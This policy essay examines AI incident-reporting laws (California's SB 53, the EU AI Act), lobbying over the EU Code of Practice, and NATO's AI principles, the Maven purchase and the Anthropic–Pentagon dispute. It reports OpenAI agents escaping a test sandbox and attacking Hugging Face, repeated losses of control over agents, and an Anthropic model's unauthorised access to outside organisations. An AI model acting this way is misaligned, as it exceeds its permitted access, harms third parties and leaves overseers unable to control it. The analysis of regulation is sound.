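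Even a compulsory report would not tell officials much. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it must include, among other things, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report goes to the state and is exempt from public records requests. A large developer that failed to file one could owe up to $1 million. Every three months, the developer would also have to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, but that summary might not mention the break-in.

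The Council of Europe convention would place no direct duties on companies, because it binds states. A company has to report an incident only if its own country's law requires it. The convention also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, except where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The answer changes with the kind of harm. Assuming that the AI Act covers the model and that the developer has signed the Code of Practice, the first report would be due as follows:

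| What the developer finds | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The model hacks another company and injures nobody | 5 days | Arguably no report |
| Thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is injured | 5 days | No report |
| The developer loses control of the model and somebody dies | 10 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| The model causes lasting disruption to critical infrastructure but no injuries | 2 days | 15 days, if the damage exceeds $1 billion |

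California's officials would usually learn of an incident after it had caused harm, when they would probably have heard about it anyway. The European rules are better designed to warn officials before harm occurs, provided they apply to models in testing.

### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

The real case closely resembled the hypothetical one, except that the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, though by then it could hardly have stayed silent for long.

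At a state assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability on set tasks, not to see whether the models would attack a real company, so the exclusion arguably did not apply. Their reading fits the statute better, but the attack would still have had to meet the other conditions.

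Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, says OpenAI filed a serious incident report under the AI Act that it may not have had to file. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If Sol was already on the European market, the reporting duty could apply to it. An attack by an unreleased model alone would be a harder case.

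OpenAI was less forthcoming about a separate incident known as RubyGems. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company but had received no formal report. The article adds that the act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. In practice, OpenAI decided which incidents to report, much as it would have under the Hiroshima Code, although a European regulator can now challenge its decision.

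### The European AI Office's first steps

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can require documents, evaluate a model, order a company to correct problems and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the office can also evaluate models before release, which would help with the systems that the reporting duty may miss.

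The EU unit that evaluates AI models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). INPO, which inspects American nuclear plants, has about ten times as many staff, and its inspectors work with a technology that changes far more slowly.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The office now expected developers to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code of Practice or to comply in some other way. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests, though the Commission did not publish a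 full list.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office had "started enforcing these rules" and had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to the attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had reportedly found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. It is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the August round.

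The clearest practical difference between the AI Act and the Hiroshima Reporting Framework is what can happen after a company gives a vague answer. OECD staff have to accept it, while the AI Office can ask again and fine the company for a misleading reply. But lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, so the office may have to win that argument first. There is no public sign that the office has fined anyone or restricted a model.

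Some lawmakers behind the AI Act wanted a more active regulator. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the European Union had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. These channels could help, because 36 people cannot watch every developer.

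### California's suit and a private one

California had taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 by early December 2026. When the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied instead on two older and broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares, and the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer connects to the internet.

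The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants would produce a penalty of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, but the penalty could be enormous if the court counted every user who saw a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

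The suit has already revealed that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A questionnaire that lets a company decide what to mention would be unlikely to expose a gap like this. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. So a legal demand got more information than voluntary disclosure had, but much less than the state wanted.

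OpenAI disputes the state's account. A spokesperson said the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is partly right, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but it is a better reason to regulate all the major laboratories than to excuse OpenAI.

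Four advocacy groups took that broader approach a few days earlier. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they start from the Hugging Face attack but sue Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. They seek a court order rather than damages, arguing that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

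Because private groups cannot sue under SB 53, these plaintiffs also rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Unlike the state, a private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by spending its own resources to counter an unlawful practice, but the groups would still have to show that they had done so.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk on the danger of catastrophe, and a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If such statements help to win the case, executives may say less in public about the risks. A duty to report specific facts would largely avoid this drawback of enforcement through lawsuits.

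### Industry access to the European code

Companies can influence binding law too, and they may try harder because more is at stake. The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice is an example, since the code determines in practice what many developers do to comply with the AI Act.

The Commission invited developers of general-purpose models to dedicated workshops with the independent experts who led the drafting of the code. Most other participants could comment in writing and attend much larger meetings. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the largest technology companies privileged access. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start, saying that the code was mainly addressed to model developers. That is a reasonable argument for asking developers whether a test is practical, but a weaker one for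 giving them more time than others to discuss which risks the code should cover.

Critics who said the code had been diluted pointed mainly to that list of risks. Under early drafts, every developer of a highly capable model would have had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, from March 2025, the experts moved that risk to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that a code must not narrow a law legislators had agreed, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process.

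The drafters could cite the act's definition, under which a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Discrimination often doesn't meet that definition, because a small and simple model can also reject job applicants unfairly. The drafters also made a partial concession to the critics in the final code, under which developers must consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, although only the four named risks are always included.

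The companies clearly had influence, but it is harder to show that they caused this change or that the public lost by it. Someone who worries mainly about biological weapons might prefer a short list that developers take seriously, while someone who worries about biased systems would see a serious loss. The industry also didn't get everything it wanted. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went far beyond the act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still comply with the act, whereas they could stay out of the Hiroshima reports without being bound by anything in their place.

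### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is a clearer case of delay. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

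In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That month a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for high-risk systems. The American government and several European ones had also pressed for lighter rules.

The delay also had a practical reason. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Yicai, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single points of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Enforcing detailed duties without standards or regulators could have cost small firms a lot of money for little benefit.

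Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this is a plausible but unproven case of corrosive capture. Industry asked for a delay and got most of it, and people whom these systems assess will wait longer for protection. But the missing standards might have forced a delay even without lobbying, though companies also help write those standards. The Omnibus delayed some duties, but it left those for general-purpose models on schedule, and legislators used it to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

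### The choice in the Council of Europe convention

The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each state declares whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to all other companies or take "other appropriate measures". The state must address the risks in some way, but it could try to do so with guidance or a voluntary code. It can change its declaration at any time.

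This clause could reduce a binding treaty to soft law for the companies that matter most to AI safety. It was a compromise between the European Union, which wanted the treaty to cover companies, and the United States and several other governments, which wanted to limit it to the public sector. From early 2023, after an American request, governments drafted the treaty in a closed group that excluded company representatives as well as advocacy groups.

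The exemption suits AI companies, but that does not show they obtained it. The United States had no general federal AI law and would have struggled to ratify a treaty that required one. A narrower treaty with more members could also protect more people than a strict one that few governments join. The exemption makes little difference to developers in the European Union, because the AI Act applies to them anyway.

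California offers a more direct example of how compromise can weaken a law. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter SB 1047, which was vetoed, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. His claim is plausible because the earlier bill would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. It would also have required annual outside audits.

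OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen its successor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change it requests would do little to keep competitors out of the market, because reporting more incidents would cost a developer little. OpenAI would still gain if its rivals had to disclose their failures, since it had just suffered a very public one.

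### Whether the laws have made AI safer

Binding laws should be judged by the same test as the voluntary commitments, which is whether they lead companies to act differently than they otherwise would. So far, it is not clear that the laws have done so.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks before SB 53 made them compulsory, so the frameworks cannot be credited to the law. The law may stop the companies from withdrawing or ignoring their frameworks, which would be valuable but is hard to observe.

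A more promising case came in August 2026, when OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical threshold for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so the law may have contributed to the pause. But OpenAI's rule is older than the law, and the company also had strong reasons to be careful weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the law contributed.

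Labels on AI-generated content provide slightly better evidence. The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and Yicai reports that more than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories to a related code. Only 16 companies ever signed the White House commitments, which included a similar promise. OpenAI has also extended its markings to audio. The timing and the number of signatories suggest that a legal deadline spread the practice further than a pledge had. But companies that make audio and images already scored well on this commitment in 2024, and the use of watermarks does not show that fewer people are deceived.

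One attack is too little evidence to judge the value of either these laws or OpenAI's pledges. When the Hugging Face attack happened, SB 53 had been in force for more than six months and the AI Act's safety duties for almost a year. But European officials could not yet enforce those duties, and California's law does not specify how developers should secure a test.

The laws' main advantage so far is that they can give officials information. The AI Office has asked for documents that companies did not volunteer, and California learned of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not published. This could lead to safer testing if officials use what they learn, but neither government has yet shown that testing has become safer as a result.

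Better evidence would require consistent records over several years, like the emissions reports that let researchers judge Responsible Care. AI laws could eventually provide such records by making developers report every loss of control over an agent. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report may omit the best-known AI incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, because the state interprets SB 53 as not requiring it to be reported.

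## NATO's principles and the military exemption

Europe's AI laws largely do not apply to military use. The law of armed conflict still binds NATO's members, and in 2021 they adopted six principles for AI. These governments buy and use the systems themselves, so they could both follow the principles and write them into contracts, but there is little public evidence that they do. Military AI does not fit the usual account of regulatory capture well. NATO's dependence on a few suppliers could give those companies influence, but in 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on stricter limits than the government wanted.

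### The six principles

Paganini (2021), in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces the principles from NATO's public summary. The last column below gives illustrations, not NATO's wording:

| Principle | What allies agreed | What it could mean for software that suggests targets |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" | Lawyers check that officers can use it and still protect civilians as the law requires |
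| Responsibility and accountability | Use appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | A named commander answers for each strike |
| Explainability and traceability | Make systems appropriately understandable and open to review | An investigator can later find out which data led to a suggestion |
| Reliability | Define each use clearly and test the system for that use throughout its life | Staff retest a tool that worked in open country before they use it in a city |
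| Governability | Allow human control, and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves | Officers can stop using it and carry on without it |
| Bias mitigation | Take steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | Testers check whether it mistakes some groups of civilians for fighters more often than others |

The principles do not ban any weapon or set a maximum error rate, and each government has a lot of room to decide what "appropriate" means. They mostly address the people who commission and use a system. A supplier has to meet them only if a buyer puts them in a contract.

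Five of NATO's six principles closely resemble those that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. An advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had proposed the US principles, so people from the technology industry probably influenced NATO's text indirectly. This is weak evidence of capture, because the principles encourage buyers to ask more of their suppliers.

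The 2024 revision kept all six principles and gave more attention to generative AI and to hostile uses such as disinformation. It also set the goal of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, using test centres affiliated with NATO's start-up programme. NATO wrote that allied facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an application is safe and follows the principles, which suggests that many could not yet do so.

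Since then NATO has mainly tried to adopt new technology faster. In 2025 allied leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into their armed forces within 24 months, which NATO describes as helping governments to "accept risk". A shorter schedule does not necessarily make systems less safe, but it leaves less time for testing, so governments would need to pay for more testers to do the same amount.

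### What the AI laws leave out

The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems that companies sell or governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to armies and civilians must still meet the act's obligations for that model, but the AI Office has no authority over how armies use it. If a police force borrows a military surveillance system, the act applies to the police's use.

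The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence entirely. Existing law adequately explains both this exemption and the EU's, though defence companies may have welcomed them. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute already excluded defence from its work.

Other international texts have the same gap. In its revised strategy, NATO recommends that responsible adoption reflect the UN General Assembly's "landmark resolution on AI". But that resolution, adopted in March 2024, covers only AI outside the military domain.

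The law of armed conflict applies whatever technology an army uses. Commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties are binding, and courts can try individuals for war crimes. The Hiroshima Code carries no sanction nearly as heavy.

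Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires governments that joined it to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Governments rarely publish the results of these reviews. They may disagree about whether planning software needs one, since it does not fire weapons and an officer makes the final decision. That argument against review is weaker if the officer has only seconds to check each suggestion.

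This body of law has few rules on how to build or test a system. A commander who relies on software with a high error rate may break the law in a particular attack, but no treaty requires the developer to measure that rate or disclose it. NATO's principles on reliability and traceability could fill part of that gap.

### From the review board to a headquarters

Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, has said the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board exists to make sure the principles are not just theoretical, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*.

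NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) sets out the procedure. People in charge of NATO's own AI projects periodically assess whether those projects follow the principles. NATO bodies must also comply with a certification standard, "once issued". Member governments can choose whether to use the board's tools in their own forces, so the board has no power over most of the alliance's weapons. Under its instructions, the board's work must also not create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

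Each member country nominates one person from government, universities, civil society or the private sector to the board. A nominee from a defence supplier could bring useful expertise, but could also help write the standard for the company's own products.

The board first met in February 2023 to start work on the certification standard, due by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated in November 2026, lists that meeting but no finished standard. The board may have completed the standard without announcing it, or replaced it with something else. Nguyen (2024), in the NATO headquarters presentation *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, listed technology developing faster than rules and standards among the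 main challenges.

| Step | Who is responsible | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Leaders of NATO's AI projects | A description of the procedure; no completed assessment appears to be public |
| Certification | Review board | Work began in 2023; no sign of a finished standard |
| Testing | NATO and national test centres | Some activity, including a first test campaign for uncrewed systems in Latvia in March 2026 |
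| Legal review | Each government | A treaty duty for most allies; results usually secret |
| Contract terms | NATO agencies and national defence ministries | Few contracts are public |

Even a finished standard might not show that a system works. The board planned a "process standard", which would certify how a team developed a system rather than how often the system makes mistakes. The chemical industry's Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness.

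### NATO's purchase of Maven

Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence and other data so that commanders can see what is happening and decide what to do. It lets 20 to 50 soldiers do analysis that once took hundreds or thousands, according to AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), which cites the *Financial Times*.

NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of a NATO version of Maven on 25 March 2025, six months after the alliance set out its requirements. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting, planning and faster decisions among the system's uses. It says commanders can use AI "safely and securely", but does not mention the six principles or the review board. However, a press release may omit relevant contract terms, and the board may have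 examined Maven privately.

Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that allies agreed to buy the system from Palantir without holding a competition, and that a NATO representative called it "active and proven" in nine member countries. NATO planned to demonstrate Maven at an exercise that spring but, for technical reasons, not to test it officially alongside other systems there. Headquarters staff were due to start using it at about the same time. They could draw on other countries' experience, but the reliability principle seems to require a test for NATO's own uses.

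Buying Maven quickly had advantages. In RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), an analyst at the British defence think tank says that military software typically takes years to buy and certify, and is usually out of date by the time anyone uses it. But a year after the purchase, Maven's users were still learning what it could do. In March 2026 a NATO admiral said "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" (Rozouvan, *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*). NATO was by then installing it in all its operational headquarters.

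The alliance also relies on American companies for cloud computing. In November 2025 Google Cloud announced a multimillion-dollar contract with the NCIA to supply a NATO training and analysis centre in Poland with a cloud service that runs without an internet connection. Keeping the service offline protects NATO's data, but it is not evidence that the contract includes requirements based on the six principles.

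### Dependence on a few suppliers

NATO gave Palantir the Maven contract without a competition and then spread the product through the alliance, which critics could see as capture. To establish that, they would have to show that Palantir influenced the decision and that the public lost by it. No public evidence shows that Palantir wrote the requirement, and NATO had a plausible reason to choose the company. Even in November 2026, some officials thought Europe had no exact equivalent, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*.

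Dependence can weaken the principles without any lobbying. Governability requires that officers be able to switch a system off, but a headquarters that has trained its staff on one system and has no replacement will be reluctant to do so. A buyer with no alternative also has less power to demand test results. European governments also worry about relying on American technology, after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

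Several governments are looking for alternatives to Palantir. France plans to have its own platform, built by several suppliers, ready for field use by mid-2027. The Netherlands wants a European replacement for its Palantir software within two years. Germany's shortlist reportedly leaves Palantir out, and a person familiar with it told Reuters that the options could meet about 80% of the country's needs within a year. These plans suggest that national armed forces can still leave Palantir if they accept a less capable system for a while. But if each country builds its own, NATO may lose some of the compatibility it bought Maven to get.

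### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic gave the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, looser terms than it gave its commercial customers, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

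On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to include permission for "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. This was a sharp change from 2024, when the department was writing guides to safe and ethical AI and planning versions for allies, according to Breaking Defense.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use an emergency production law to make it supply Claude without its usage limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk under two different laws.

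Two courts have reached opposite results, partly because the laws differ:

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation | Upheld the other, 2–1 |
| On the motive | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views |
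| On the risk | No reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model | Anthropic could restrict Claude through the training of each new version |

*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November.

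The department has a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, and that soldiers could die if a model refused an instruction during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that the San Francisco judge gave too little weight to this uncertainty. But the department could have dealt with it by choosing another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Blacklisting Anthropic went much further, and the company says it has lost billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

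The dispute also shows that NATO's principles do little for a supplier that agrees with them. A clause permitting any lawful use is compatible with the lawfulness principle but does nothing to secure the other five. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it did not think Claude was reliable enough to do the job safely. The department can still test Claude's replacements and restrict its own use of them, so the clause does not in itself break the American promise to NATO. But Anthropic could not enforce that promise, because governments had made it only to one another.

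This is close to the opposite of capture, because the government overruled a company that wanted more restraint. Safeguards may still weaken as a result. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If contracts go to the companies that set the fewest conditions, standards can fall without any lobbying. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the government's demands or risk a designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

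### NATO's case and the limits of public evidence

NATO's best argument for shared principles is that they would help its members work together. Resilience Media's *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability* describes how the 32 members often struggle to connect their radios, sensors and data. They also do not all have the same legal duties. If a Dutch officer and an American officer use the same software in a joint headquarters, and Dutch lawyers cannot find out how it selects targets, the lawyers may forbid the Dutch officer to act on its suggestions. Agreeing in advance on testing and records would prevent this and help keep the least cautious member's practice from becoming the norm.

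Armed forces have their own reasons to follow some of the principles. An unreliable system can lose a battle or kill the soldiers who use it, so commanders should want thorough tests. They have less to lose from errors that mainly harm foreign civilians, and outside checks would matter most for those errors.

Outsiders can hardly tell whether NATO's system works. The full 2021 strategy is not public, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, and Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that NATO released only a summary of the revised strategy in 2024. NATO has not published the Maven contract either. Some of this secrecy is necessary, because an enemy who knew how Maven recognises a tank could learn to hide one. But NATO would tell an enemy nothing useful by disclosing whether the certification standard exists and whether anyone assessed Maven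 against the six principles before officers began to use it.
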